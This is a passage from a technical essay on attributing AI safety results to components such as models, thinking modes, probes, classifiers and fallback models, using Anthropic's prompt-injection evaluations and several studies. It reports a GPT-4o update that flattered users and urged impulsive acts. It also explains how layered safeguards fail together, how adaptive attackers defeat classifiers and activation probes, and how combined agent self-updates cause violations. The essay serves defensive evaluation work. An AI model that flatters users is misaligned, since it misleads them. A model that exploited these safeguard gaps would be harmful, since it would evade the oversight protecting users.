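An attribution also depends on each configuration matching its label. In September, Anthropic disclosed that Gray Swan had found an error in its earlier evaluations. The runs of Claude 5 models labelled "without thinking" had used adaptive thinking. Unlike with older models, the programming interface now turned thinking on by default whenever a tester left the setting blank.

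The division of the 6.85 points is unaffected because it uses only runs with thinking on. But the July card also seems to provide the eight rates needed to divide the drop from 17.44% for Opus 4.8 without thinking or probes to 0.18% for Opus 5 with both. If the model changes first, the failure rate appears to fall to 0.41%, so the model's credit is 17.03 points. Turning thinking on then appears to raise the rate to 0.56%, for a credit of −0.15 points, and adding the probes accounts for the remaining 0.38 points.

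These credits add up to the total change of 17.26 points, but two of them are wrong. The step credited to the model also turned thinking on, and the step credited to thinking compared two runs that both used thinking. A developer could have caught the mistake by checking whether the stored outputs from the "without thinking" runs contained any reasoning.

The corrected results show how misleading the labels were. In July, Opus 5's coding failures appeared to be slightly more common with thinking (0.56%) than without it (0.41%). In September, they were less common with thinking (2.68%) than without it (3.61%). The computer-use results changed even more. The July failure rates were 0.54% with thinking and supposedly 0.39% without it. In September, the rate was about 20 times lower with thinking (0.18%) than without it (3.57%). The two cards also differ in other ways, so the label correction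 can't account for all of these shifts.

The mislabelled runs still show roughly how much results can differ between similar configurations, because both July runs of Opus 5 used some form of thinking. One had about 45 successes in 13 scenarios and the other about 33 in 8.

### An older model behind the new one

Opus 5 with thinking and no probes failed 0.56% of the time in July and 2.68% in September. The number of coding scenarios with at least one success rose from 13 to 27. With probes, the failure rate rose from 0.18% to 0.39%. Anthropic doesn't compare these figures or explain the rise in the September card.

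The card does describe one relevant change to the test. Some Claude models run behind classifiers that look for dangerous requests about cybersecurity or biology, and when a classifier blocks a request, an older model answers it instead. The September evaluations were the first to include this fallback. In the coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5 and none of those sent to Sonnet 5.

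The fallback may have contributed to the rise, since Opus 4.8 is much easier to attack. If 57% of attempts had met Opus 4.8 at its July rate of 7.03% and the rest had met Opus 5 at 0.56%, the total would be about 4.2%, not 2.68%. This mismatch doesn't rule out the fallback, because the requests that trigger the classifier may differ from the others. Running Opus 5 in the September test with the fallback off would show how much the fallback contributed, but the card doesn't include such a run.

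Anthropic does trace the failures listed for Fable 5.1 to the model that produced them. The listed coding failure rate is 9.26%, much worse than Opus 5's, but Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests and accounts for all of the failures. Attacks succeeded in 9.77% of the cases that Opus 4.8 answered and in none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

Zero successes in 369 cases would not be very surprising even if the true rate were 0.5%. The classifier also determined which cases reached Fable 5.1, so they may have been easier to handle safely. The stronger attacker had no success in the 2,826 cases that Fable 5.1 answered itself, although its overall success rate was 56.87%. This is better evidence because the sample is larger, but it has the same selection problem.

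Even with the failures traced this precisely, Anthropic has a choice of which component to repair. It could make the classifier less likely to divert ordinary coding tasks, or use a more robust model as the fallback. Either repair might prevent most of these failures, as with the 20 remaining failures in the invented example. Anthropic says only that it is working on the "interaction effects between the different classifiers".

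The fallback doesn't make every test worse. On a separate prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, attacks succeeded in 0.06% of the cases that the fallback model answered for Fable 5.1 and in 0.07% of those that Fable 5.1 answered itself, a negligible difference. But in a browsing test, Opus 4.8 took over in 11% of attempts and accounted for 20 of the 29 successful attacks. The failure rate was therefore about 17% when Opus 4.8 took over and about 1% when Fable 5.1 handled the whole session.

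Replacing Opus 5 with Sonnet 5 also removed the fallback, because Opus 4.8 answered none of Sonnet 5's requests. The 1.69 points credited to the model in the September division therefore combine the effects of both changes. To separate them, a developer would need at least the failure rates for Opus 5 with the fallback off.

### When thinking helps and when it hurts

Some components have opposite effects in different tests. Without extra safeguards, thinking lowers Opus 4.8's failure rate in coding from 17.44% to 7.03%. When the same model uses a web browser, thinking raises the rate from 17.8% to 31.5%. These figures are from July, but they should be sound because the labelling error affected only Claude 5 models.

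Whether thinking gets credit or blame in a combined total depends on the mix of tasks. If a share $w$ of the tests is coding and the rest is browsing, the failure rate changes by

$$-10.41\,w+13.7\,(1-w)$$

percentage points when thinking is on. This is zero when $w$ is about 0.57. Thinking reduces total failures if coding makes up more than 57% of the mix and increases them if it makes up less.

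A developer can also choose the mix unintentionally. A third test, on computer use, shows thinking raising Opus 4.8's failure rate from 6.21% to 7.14%. Pooling the attempts from all three tests gives a failure rate of 14.9% without thinking and 9.7% with it. Averaging the three tests' rates equally gives 13.8% without thinking and 15.2% with it. Pooling favors thinking because the coding test has 8,000 attempts and the browsing test only 1,290, and those counts are unrelated to how people use the model.

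No choice of weights makes the tests fully comparable, because their attacks differ. The browsing attacks came from professional red-teamers, who test systems by attacking them, while Shade generated the coding attacks. The failure rates of 31.5% in one test and 7.03% in the other partly reflect how good the attacks were.

The reversal disappears when safeguards are on. Thinking then lowers Opus 4.8's coding rate from 4.11% to 2.09% and leaves its browsing rate at 0.08%, so it helps or makes no difference for any mix of these two tasks. A developer who always runs the safeguards can therefore ignore the reversal. If they relied on the results without safeguards, they might turn thinking off for browsing and gain nothing.

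Two components can also swap ranks from one test to another. For Opus 5 in September, adding thinking and probes reduces failures by almost the same amount in coding and in computer use, but their Shapley values are very different in the two tests.

| Credit in percentage points | Coding | Computer use |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 0.48 | 3.25 |
| Probes | 2.74 | 0.14 |
| Total | 3.22 | 3.39 |

Probes get 85% of the credit in coding, and thinking gets 96% in computer use. The computer-use result is less reliable because the roughly 100 successes without thinking or probes came from only 4 of the 14 scenarios. The table is still a good reason for a developer to keep the tests separate, because averaging them would suggest that thinking and probes are about equally useful, which is false for both tasks.

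### Two safeguards behind one switch

The browsing test in the July card has 129 environments with ten attempts each. Anthropic reports results without safeguards and with "auto mode", which combines two safeguards. The probes check the model's inputs, and a classifier blocks potentially dangerous tool calls.

| Model, with thinking on | Without safeguards | With auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% |
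| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% |

If auto mode counts as a single component, the Shapley value attributes 13.94 points of the 31.5-point reduction to the new model and 17.56 to auto mode. The ratio method fails because no attack succeeded in the final configuration, though zero successes in 1,290 attempts doesn't prove that the true rate is zero.

The data are not enough to divide auto mode's credit between the probes and the classifier, because the card covers only two of the four configurations, with both safeguards off and with both on. For Opus 4.8, auto mode lowers the failure rate from 31.5% to 0.08%, a drop of 31.42 percentage points. Even assuming that adding a safeguard never makes things worse, the failure rate with either safeguard alone could be anywhere between those two figures. The probes' Shapley value could therefore be anything from zero to the full 31.42 points. An equal split would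 satisfy the symmetry axiom only if the two safeguards had the same effect, which nobody has shown.

Anthropic argues that the layers fail independently because they act at different points. Independence would help, but it wouldn't be enough to determine each layer's failure rate. The two layers together would let through about the observed number of attacks if each let through about 5%, or if the probes let through 30%, as they did for Opus 4.8 in coding, and the classifier let through less than 1%. Acting at different points also doesn't guarantee independence. OpenAI's checks on prompts and images act at different points, but they missed the same images somewhat more often than independent checks would have.

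The September card repeats the browsing test in 110 environments, again with auto mode as a single switch. A full division between the probes and the classifier would require two more runs for each model, one with each alone. The probes-only run would be more useful because Claude Cowork, the product in which Anthropic ran the test, always uses the probes. Comparing that run with the auto mode result would show how many more attacks the classifier stops when a user turns auto mode on.

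## What goes wrong when components interact

Anthropic tested every combination of model, thinking and probes, so it could see that the same probes protect one model far better than another. Most developers have too many components to do this, so they test some configurations and assume that the others will behave predictably. Even a developer who tests every combination relies on similar assumptions when interpreting the shares.

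### Two harmless changes and 60 failures

The simplest assumption is that separate effects add up. Suppose a company makes two updates to an assistant that drafts replies to customers' emails. One lets the assistant read account records, and the other lets it send replies without an employee's approval. The company runs 1,000 tests in each configuration and counts a failure whenever private data reaches the wrong person.

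| Account access | Automatic sending | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 0 |
| off | on | 0 |
| on | on | 60 |

Account access alone causes no failures because employees catch every bad draft, and automatic sending alone causes none because the assistant has no private data to leak. Together, the two updates cause 60 failures. Sequential attribution assigns all 60 to whichever update is added last. One-at-a-time attribution assigns none to either update, leave-one-out attribution assigns 60 to each, and the Shapley value assigns 30 to each. Withdrawing either update would prevent all 60 failures, and then withdrawing the other would prevent no more, so the Shapley value of 30 doesn't correctly predict the effect of either withdrawal.

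A developer can detect the problem by comparing three numbers, which would be equal if the effects added up.

| | Sum of one-at-a-time effects | Joint effect | Sum of leave-one-out effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two safeguards from the thousand requests (failures prevented) | 1,700 | 980 | 260 |
| Two updates to the email assistant (failures caused) | 0 | 60 | 120 |

With two components, the numbers fall from left to right if the components overlap and rise if they depend on each other. The developer should then report the effect as joint and look for a way to repair the combination. Here, the company could require approval only for replies that contain account data. That would keep most of the benefit of both updates, but the company would not discover this repair by splitting the 60 failures, whatever method it used.

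Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution*, looked for such pairs in agents that update their own memory, prompts, skills and tools. They produced the updates with established self-improvement methods, without an attacker, and ran each pair in the same four configurations as above. They kept only the pairs in which the original agent was safe and each update alone kept it safe and useful. Of these 1,411 pairs, 43 caused a safety violation when applied together. The rate was 14% on one benchmark and 1.5% on another, but it depends heavily on how the researchers formed the pairs, so neither figure is a general estimate.

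Testing every pair isn't always enough. Zhang and colleagues also examined 716 sets of three updates in which all seven smaller configurations were safe, and 18 of them became unsafe once the agent had all three. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) uses a deliberately small counterexample to prove that checking components one by one can't guarantee that the combined system is safe. In it, two agents that can't reach a forbidden capability separately can reach it together. The experiments are better evidence that the problem occurs in practice.

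The number of combinations grows quickly. With ten versions each of an agent's memory, prompts and tools, there are 300 cross-component pairs and 1,000 triples, and an eleventh version of the memory adds another 120 combinations. Zhang and colleagues therefore check combinations while the agent runs. Their monitor records groups of versions that are likely to interact and checks an action only when every version in a group is in use. It reduced the 43 pairwise failures to 3 while checking between 20% and 34% of actions, depending on the benchmark. An existing method, which re-evaluates the whole system after each update, left 12.

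### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company often tests many small training changes independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates it before release. This update included changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data.

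Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's "early assessment" was that the changes may have made the model sycophantic when combined. One change rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up, and users sometimes prefer to hear that they are right. The company believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

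This case resembles the email assistant, but the evidence for an interaction is much weaker. OpenAI had no pre-release evaluation that tracked sycophancy, so the changes had looked beneficial only by other measures. Each change may have made the model slightly more sycophantic by itself, and the effects could have added up without interacting. To find out, OpenAI would have to measure sycophancy in models trained with each change separately and with the changes combined, and it published no such results.

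Testing the combination didn't prevent the release either. The combined model did well in OpenAI's offline evaluations and in a small user trial, although some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. A developer who tests every configuration can still miss an interaction if the failure total doesn't include the kind of failure it causes.

OpenAI first changed the system prompt, which removed much of the harm before the company restored the old model. Changing the prompt was therefore an effective repair, even though nobody had identified the prompt as the source of the harm.

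### When one component duplicates another

Leave-one-out attribution assumes that no other component can take over from the one removed. The office team that Lu and colleagues tested violates this assumption because it has two identical agents. For that team, the rank correlation between leave-one-out and Shapley values was only 0.10 to 0.50, where 1 means both methods rank the agents in the same order. The average across all four benchmarks was 0.66 to 0.82.

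Leave-one-out attribution assigned values close to zero to most of the agents, not only to the identical pair. Duplication can't fully explain this, since the calendar, project and analytics agents each have tools that no other agent has. Some of the disagreement between the two methods may also be noise, because random variation can easily reorder values that are all close to zero.

When two components both look dispensable, the safe procedure is to delete one and measure again before deleting the other. The developer can find duplicates in advance by removing suspected pairs together and checking whether the effect is much larger than the sum of their separate effects. If it is, the pair should count as one component, or as one group under the Owen value.

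Duplicates can be hard to recognize because they needn't look alike. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied safeguards that inspect an agent's proposed actions before the agent carries them out. One safeguard was a set of 174 text-matching rules, and four others were language models acting as judges. Adding rules about cloud services cut the share of dangerous actions that the rule set missed from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges missed. A crude blocklist that missed 86% of the dangerous actions alone still caught two or three that each group of three judges missed. A safeguard's results when tested alone were therefore a poor guide to what it would add to the others.

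### When a configuration can't run

The Shapley value requires a total for every configuration, including those in which the system can't start. For example, suppose an orchestrator and two workers together solve 60 of 100 tasks, or 40 if one worker is missing. The orchestrator has no tools, so it solves nothing alone, and the workers do nothing until it assigns them a subtask. If the developer scores every configuration that can't start as zero, the orchestrator's Shapley value is 33.3 tasks and each worker's is 13.3.

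The orchestrator gets more than half the credit because the team solves no tasks without it. A ten-line script that handed out the subtasks would get the same credit if the team solved the same tasks. To learn how good the orchestrator is, the developer should replace it with such a script instead of removing it. If the team then solves 55 tasks, the orchestrator's judgment adds 5 solved tasks.

The zeros also affect the workers' values. With the orchestrator always present, a worker contributes 40 tasks if it joins first and 20 if it joins second, for an average of 30. The calculation that includes stalled configurations gives the 20 twice the weight of the 40, because a worker that joins early often joins before the orchestrator and so contributes nothing. This brings the Shapley value closer to leave-one-out attribution, which uses only the 20.

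Lu and colleagues found the same effect in real teams. When they recalculated the Shapley values with the indispensable agent always present, the correlation between Shapley and leave-one-out attributions for the remaining agents fell by an average of 0.113. Some of the agreement between the two methods therefore came from configurations that barely worked, which makes that agreement a weaker reason to use leave-one-out, the method that needs less computation.

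The usual sign of this problem is a block of configurations that all lack the same component and have the same very low usefulness. The developer can keep that component in every configuration and divide the total among the others, or replace it with a minimal version. Asking a language model to estimate what the team would have done without the agent takes less compute than real runs but is unreliable. On the Minecraft planning tasks, such estimates disagreed with real runs 30% to 52% of the time, mostly by predicting success where the team had failed.

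### When layers fail together

Developers often multiply the miss rates of successive safeguards, which assumes that the misses are independent. If two filters each miss 100 of 1,000 harmful requests, this method predicts that 10 requests will get past both, but the actual number is 50 if half of the requests missed by one filter are also missed by the other.

Each filter's Shapley value falls only 4%, from 495 prevented failures in the first case to 475 in the second, even though five times as many requests get through. The leave-one-out effect is more sensitive, falling from 90 to 50.

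Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relationship. If two layers that see the same inputs have miss rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share that gets past both is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

The first term is the result under independence. For two filters that each miss 10% of cases, a correlation of 0.44 between their misses raises the share that both miss from 1% to 5%.

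Yang's measurements include a pair very close to this example. Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of 560 dangerous actions. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same action 1.1% of the time, but they did so 5.2% of the time. The rule set missed 13.4% on its own and 1.3% together with one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected under independence. Yang also calculates how many independent layers would leave the same share of failures, which is about 1.3 for the two judges and about 2.1 for the rule set and judge.

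This is decent evidence for combining safeguards that work in different ways, but the rule set's developers had tuned it on one of the three collections of test actions and added rules after it failed on cases from another. On the third, it missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions, and its misses overlapped considerably more with the judges' misses. Yang also didn't test against an attacker who adapts to the safeguards.

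Two filters can miss the same requests even when they share no flaw. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 requests are hard, and each filter independently misses a random half of those and none of the others. Each filter then misses 100 requests, and 50 get past both. Yang could attribute 32% to 62% of the correlation between judges to differences in difficulty, depending on the method. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against automated attacks and couldn't show that any pair's failures were more strongly correlated than those of two attack runs on a model with no safeguards.

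The cause of the overlap determines what a repair will achieve. The following table covers the case where the developer halves one filter's misses from 100 to 50.

| Relationship between the misses | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 5 |
| Same requests are hard for both filters | 50 | 25 |
| Shared flaw, which the repair leaves in place | 50 | 50 |
| Shared flaw, which the repair removes from one filter | 50 | 0 |

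Shared flaws are common even in work that people do separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared programs that different people had written separately from the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The paper also cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues of code from twelve AI models, in which a majority vote among five programs achieved less than half the gain in reliability that it would have if the programs had failed independently.

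The error from assuming independence grows with the number of layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of multiple safeguards with techniques that each fail 1% of the time. If five such techniques fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is one in ten billion. But if 1% of one technique's failures have a cause that also defeats the other four, the chance is about one in ten thousand, a million times higher. Reliability engineers call the fraction of failures with a shared cause the beta factor.

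A developer can check for such causes by running all the layers on the same requests and recording which requests each layer misses. If the joint miss rate is well above the product of the separate rates, the developer can then compare the layers within each category of request. Misses that are independent within categories suggest that the layers fail together because some categories are harder than others. Any overlap that remains suggests a shared flaw, although it can also come from differences in difficulty within categories that are too broad.

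### When other components or attackers adapt

Every marginal contribution assumes that the other components stay the same, but retraining can change them. If a developer trains a model with the filter on and penalizes only the harmful answers that reach the user, the model learns nothing from the requests that the filter stops and may get worse at refusing them. If it does, the filter's leave-one-out effect rises even though the filter hasn't changed. Similarly, when a researcher removes one part of a neural network, other parts can compensate.

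A component's share of the credit can also mislead because attackers adapt. Suppose a test set has 950 attacks of a common kind and 50 of a rare kind, and each kind has its own filter that stops it completely. The filter for the rare kind gets 5% of the credit. If the developer removes it because of that low share, attackers can switch to the rare kind and succeed every time.

Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how much a safeguard's apparent strength depends on the attacker. A classifier that reviewed prompts and answers reduced one automated attacker's success rate from 74% to 3%. A second attacker, which rewrote its own prompts and had a thirtieth of the first's search budget, succeeded 19% of the time against the same classifier. Another safeguard, which read the model's internal activations, distinguished ordinary harmful prompts from harmless ones fairly well but blocked none of the prompts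 optimized against it.

Layers can also change the input to later layers, for example by adding text to the prompt. Alotaibi and Ahmed predicted from tests of the individual safeguards that the complete set would wrongly refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%. The complete set also let through more attacks than expected from the individual tests, in every comparison with enough data to tell.

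A developer who suspects adaptation can repeat an old measurement after retraining or with a new attacker. If an unchanged component's contribution has changed by more than the noise, the old shares no longer apply. For attacks, the developer can let the attacker start afresh against each important configuration with the same budget. The results describe how each configuration performs under attack, but the developer can no longer trace individual requests from one configuration to the next because the requests differ.

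People are part of many systems, and they adapt too. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), Nancy Leveson warned that safety defenses tend to degrade as organizations try to save money and work faster. At the Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, for example, managers had cut staff, postponed maintenance and eliminated refrigeration before the 1984 gas disaster. A company that adds a good filter could likewise start spending less on training the model, and a test that switches the filter on and off over one afternoon would not capture that change.

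### Measuring interactions directly

Developers can also report interactions as results in their own right. Let $u(S)$ again be the number of failures that the components in $S$ prevent. The interaction between components $i$ and $j$ when those in $S$ are already in place is

$$\delta_{ij}(S)=u(S\cup\{i,j\})-u(S\cup\{i\})-u(S\cup\{j\})+u(S).$$

It is zero if the two effects add up, negative if they overlap and positive if they reinforce each other. When $S$ is empty, it is the pair's dividend from the proof of the Shapley value. The Shapley interaction index averages it over all sets of the other components:

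$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\not\ni i,j}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\delta_{ij}(S).$$

In Anthropic's results with the stronger attacker, switching from Opus 5 to Sonnet 5, turning thinking on and adding probes all had positive Shapley values. The index adds the interactions between these changes, given below in percentage points.

| Pair | Before the third change | After the third change | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
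| Model and probes | −65.15 | −69.01 | −67.08 |
| Model and thinking | 26.82 | 22.96 | 24.89 |
| Thinking and probes | 4.78 | 0.92 | 2.85 |

Changing the model can increase failures because its interaction with the probes is large and negative. Without probes or thinking, switching to Sonnet 5 lowers the failure rate by 44.64 points. When the probes are already on, the interaction of −65.15 changes that reduction to −20.51, so the same switch raises the failure rate by 20.51 points. The interaction in the second row arises because thinking makes Sonnet 5 safer and Opus 5 slightly less safe.

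Interactions are harder to measure than marginal contributions. Each interaction combines four totals instead of two, so if the errors are independent and equal in size, the developer needs twice as many tests per configuration for the same precision. With ten components, measuring each of the 45 pairs once, with the other components in their reference states, takes 56 configurations, but calculating the full index takes all 1,024.

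The index can also be misleading when three components interact. If the email assistant's 60 failures had also required a third update, no two updates alone would have caused any failures. Each pair's interaction would be 0 without the third update and 60 with it, so the index would be 30 for each of the three pairs, or 90 in total. The Shapley-Taylor index, a variant whose terms add up to the total change in failures, would give each pair 20. From either index, a reader could wrongly conclude that the updates interact in pairs. Reporting each pair's interaction with and without the third update, as in the table above, avoids this but becomes impractical with many components.

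### Accidents with no faulty component

Leveson goes further in her objection to component-based safety analysis, arguing that an accident can happen when every component works as intended. Her 2004 paper describes a computer-controlled chemical reactor in England. The programmers were told that if a fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were. A sensor reported low oil in a gearbox just after catalyst had entered the reactor, when the computer had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water. The computer sounded the alarm and kept the flow low, so the reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air.

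No component had failed, so more reliable components would not have helped. Leveson concludes that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it arises from how components interact, and that statements about the safety of a single valve are meaningless without its context. She is also skeptical of root causes, because an investigator can always trace events further back and tends to stop on finding someone suitable to blame. In her own model, STAMP, safety is a problem of control, and an accident happens when nothing in the system's design, operation or management enforces the limits that keep it safe.

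Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, applies the model to a 2014 explosion at a Shell plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. A protective system closed, as designed, to keep liquid out of the plant's flare, but this also trapped gas in the reactor. Everyone believed that the catalyst couldn't react with the chemical that workers used to warm the reactor. Early tests had supported that belief, but the catalyst's composition had since changed and nobody had repeated the tests.

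Several researchers have applied this approach to AI. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that a model's scores on safety or alignment benchmarks describe a component and can't establish that the system is safe. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses Leveson's model and STPA, the hazard analysis based on it, to trace how people could lose control of an AI system. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that itself performs hazard analyses. One hazard it identifies is that the tool could email a report with unresolved validation errors, a problem with the surrounding process rather than with any particular language model.

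The best reply is that attribution can ask what would happen if a component changed, and a component can make a difference without being defective. In the reactor, a rule that let the water flow keep increasing during an alarm would probably have prevented the accident, so a counterfactual test identifies the existing rule as a cause even though the computer followed it perfectly. *Component Reliability and System Safety* (Ladkin, 2018) defends such tests, which Ladkin uses in his own method of accident analysis, and applies them to organizations as well as machines. His example is a break-in to his research group's computers. One cause was that the university's network administrators had not kept out unauthorized users, although his group thought they had agreed to.

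Counterfactual causes don't need shares that add up to a total, either. *Responsibility and blame* defines a component's degree of responsibility as 1 if changing it alone would have changed the outcome, 1/2 if one other component would have to change first, and 1/3 if two would. Both updates to the email assistant get 1, because withdrawing either prevents the failures. Two identical filters that stop the same request each get 1/2, so this measure also gives credit to a backup, which leave-one-out attribution does not.

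Ladkin adds that civil aviation became one of the safest complex technologies by rigorously pursuing component reliability. This shows that reliable components are valuable, but not that they are enough. Kroll and colleagues cite a counterexample from the same industry, Boeing's 737 MAX 8. Boeing had argued to regulators that a new subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence of its safety. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX in ways that Boeing hadn't explained to pilots, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

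In an earlier exchange with Ladkin, Leveson (2013) wrote in *Sorry about message just sent* that her model includes the older ones and rejects only the assumption that a system is the sum of its parts. Measuring configurations doesn't require that assumption, and the developer's table records the 60 failures whether or not any component is to blame. The developer makes the assumption when it divides the 60 into shares and presents each as the property of one update. Leveson's objection therefore applies much more to the shares than to the measurements.

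A rule, an alarm and an unlucky moment combined to cause the reactor accident. A developer who lists only the computer, the valves and the sensors as components would never vary the rule, and so could not measure its effect. STPA can help here, because analysts using it work out which control actions would be dangerous in which circumstances before they run any tests. Leveson reports that when an American research institute compared several methods on the design of a nuclear plant, only STPA found the scenario behind an incident that had already happened there. The details are proprietary, so this is weak evidence that STPA is better than the alternatives. Still, using the scenarios from such an analysis as additional test cases takes little extra work. Without a test in which the alarm sounds just after the catalyst goes in, every configuration of the reactor would have a failure total of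 zero.

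## Measuring the configurations and checking the result

Once a developer has chosen the test cases and the components, most of the remaining work is running the system in different configurations. Each additional on/off component doubles the number of configurations. Anthropic's coding test uses 8,000 attempts per configuration, so the eight configurations of three components took 64,000 attempts. Ten components have 1,024 configurations, which would take about 8.2 million attempts.

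With few components, a developer can run every combination. *ShapleyFlow* (2026), for example, runs all 16 combinations of upgrades in a workflow of four components, with nine models. With ten components, running only some of the combinations may be enough.

| Plan for ten components | Configurations | Attempts at 8,000 each | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 11 | 88,000 | Each component's effect in the finished system |
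| Leave-one-out and one-at-a-time | 22 | 176,000 | Each component's credit when it comes last and when it comes first |
| One-at-a-time and all pairs | 56 | 448,000 | Every two-way interaction, with the other components in their reference states |
| 20 random orders | about 150 | 1.2 million | An estimate of every Shapley value |
| Everything | 1,024 | 8.2 million | Every Shapley value and every interaction |

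The last row exaggerates the cost of the Shapley value, because 8,000 attempts per configuration are far more than it needs. The Shapley value averages many measurements, so their errors partly cancel. Let $\sigma$ be the standard error of the failure rate in one configuration, and assume that the errors are independent and equally large. A leave-one-out effect is the difference between two rates, so its standard error is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, or about 1.41σ. With all $2^n$ configurations, the weights in the Shapley formula give

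$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i)=\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\binom{n-1}{k}^{-1}},$$

which is only 0.22σ for ten components. About 185 attempts in each of the 1,024 configurations would therefore measure a Shapley value as precisely as 8,000 attempts in each of 11 configurations measure a leave-one-out effect. That is 190,000 attempts in total, about twice the cost of leave-one-out instead of 93 times.

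In practice the saving will be smaller. Configurations with few safeguards fail more often, which usually makes their rates noisier. An attacker that learns from its earlier attempts needs its full number of attempts in every configuration, because a shorter attack is weaker. The developer also has to build all 1,024 configurations and check that each one matches its label. Anthropic's mislabelled runs show that this is easy to get wrong even with a handful of configurations.

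### Sampling random orders

A developer who can't build every configuration can estimate the Shapley values from a random sample of orders:

1. Draw a random order of the components.
2. Carry out sequential attribution in that order.
3. Repeat with new random orders and average each component's credits.

If component $i$'s credits have a standard deviation of $s_i$ across $m$ sampled orders, the standard error of its average is $s_i/\sqrt{m}$.

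This error shrinks slowly, as the three changes that turned Opus 5 alone into Sonnet 5 with thinking and probes illustrate. The change of model got between 0.22 and 3.46 points of credit, depending on the order, with a standard deviation of 1.46. Sampling is unnecessary with only six orders, but 100 random draws would estimate the Shapley value of 1.69 with a standard error of 0.15, and halving that error would take 400 draws.

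Sampling is much more efficient if each order is also run in reverse. When two components interact, each comes second in one of the two orders, so the average splits the interaction equally between them, as the Shapley value does. If components interact only in pairs, a single order and its reverse give the exact Shapley value of every component. The three components in Anthropic's test also have a small three-way interaction, so the averages still vary a little. The model's average is 1.88 points for two of the three possible pairs of orders and 1.30 for the other. For the same number of runs, the standard error is about a quarter of that with unpaired orders.

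In epidemiology, Ferguson and colleagues suggest sampling at least 1,000 orders. Their stroke study had ten risk factors, and each step was a computer simulation. For a developer with ten components, 1,000 orders would pass through nearly all of the 1,024 configurations, so running every configuration would be simpler. Sampling is most useful when there are many components. Twenty components have more than a million configurations, but 50 orders pass through at most 952 of them.

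Ferguson and colleagues also point out that averaging over enough orders removes the random error from their simulations. A developer gets the same benefit by running new tests for each order. Reusing a configuration's result in later orders takes fewer tests, but then $s_i/\sqrt{m}$ covers only the error from sampling orders, not the noise in the tests.

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) samples sets of components instead of orders. The components are the tools of a single agent, such as a calculator or a stock-price lookup. The method runs the agent with all its tools, then without each tool in turn, and then with randomly chosen sets of tools. For eight tools, Horovicz samples half of the remaining sets, which takes about 130 runs instead of 256. At the same fraction, 20 tools would still take more than 500,000 runs.

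The scores were stable when Horovicz repeated the procedure three times on nine prompts. But the agent had only three tools, which make only eight possible sets, so this test is weak evidence that sampling works. AgentSHAP measures how similar the agent's answer is to the one it gives with all tools. A developer interested in safety would have to count failures instead, because a harmful answer can change a lot and still be harmful.

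### Error bars by scenario

The noise in the tests is harder to estimate than the noise from sampling orders. Attempts within a scenario are alike, so Anthropic's 8,000 attempts in 40 scenarios contain less information than 8,000 independent attempts would. Error bars that ignore this are usually too narrow.

The standard solution is to resample whole scenarios, which statisticians call a cluster bootstrap:

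1. For every configuration, record the number of failures in each scenario.
2. Draw 40 scenarios at random from the original 40, putting each one back before the next draw. Some will appear several times and others not at all.
3. Using this same draw for every configuration, recalculate the failure rates, the credits and the interactions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few thousand times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the results is the error bar.

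An easily attacked scenario tends to raise the failure rate in every configuration. If the developer tests all the configurations on the same draw of scenarios, subtracting one rate from another cancels much of that rise. With separate draws it would not cancel, and the error bars on the credits would usually be wider.

For Opus 5 with thinking and probes, treating the 14 successes as independent gave a range of 0.10% to 0.29% for the failure rate. Resampling scenarios widens it to about 0.04% to 0.35%, assuming that the four scenarios with any success contributed equally. About 1.5% of the resampled sets would contain no successes. The range would be wider still if most of the successes came from one scenario. Outside readers can't do the calculation exactly because Anthropic's tables give the number of scenarios with any success but not the number of successes in each.

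For credits in percentage points, there is a shortcut. The Shapley value is additive, so the developer can calculate component $i$'s credit separately in each of the $J$ scenarios. If every scenario has the same number of attempts, the overall credit is the average $\bar\phi_i$ of these credits $\phi_{ij}$, and its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\bar\phi_i)=\sqrt{\frac{\sum_{j}(\phi_{ij}-\bar\phi_i)^2}{J(J-1)}}.$$

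This also works for leave-one-out effects and for credits in a fixed order. It doesn't work directly for percentages of the total, which need resampling because the total also varies.

Both methods become unreliable when a few scenarios produce almost all the failures, as in Anthropic's computer-use test. The developer then needs more scenarios, because more attempts in the same ones would hardly help. The error bars also don't cover mistakes that affect every scenario, such as a grader that misses one kind of failure.

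### How much leave-one-out saves

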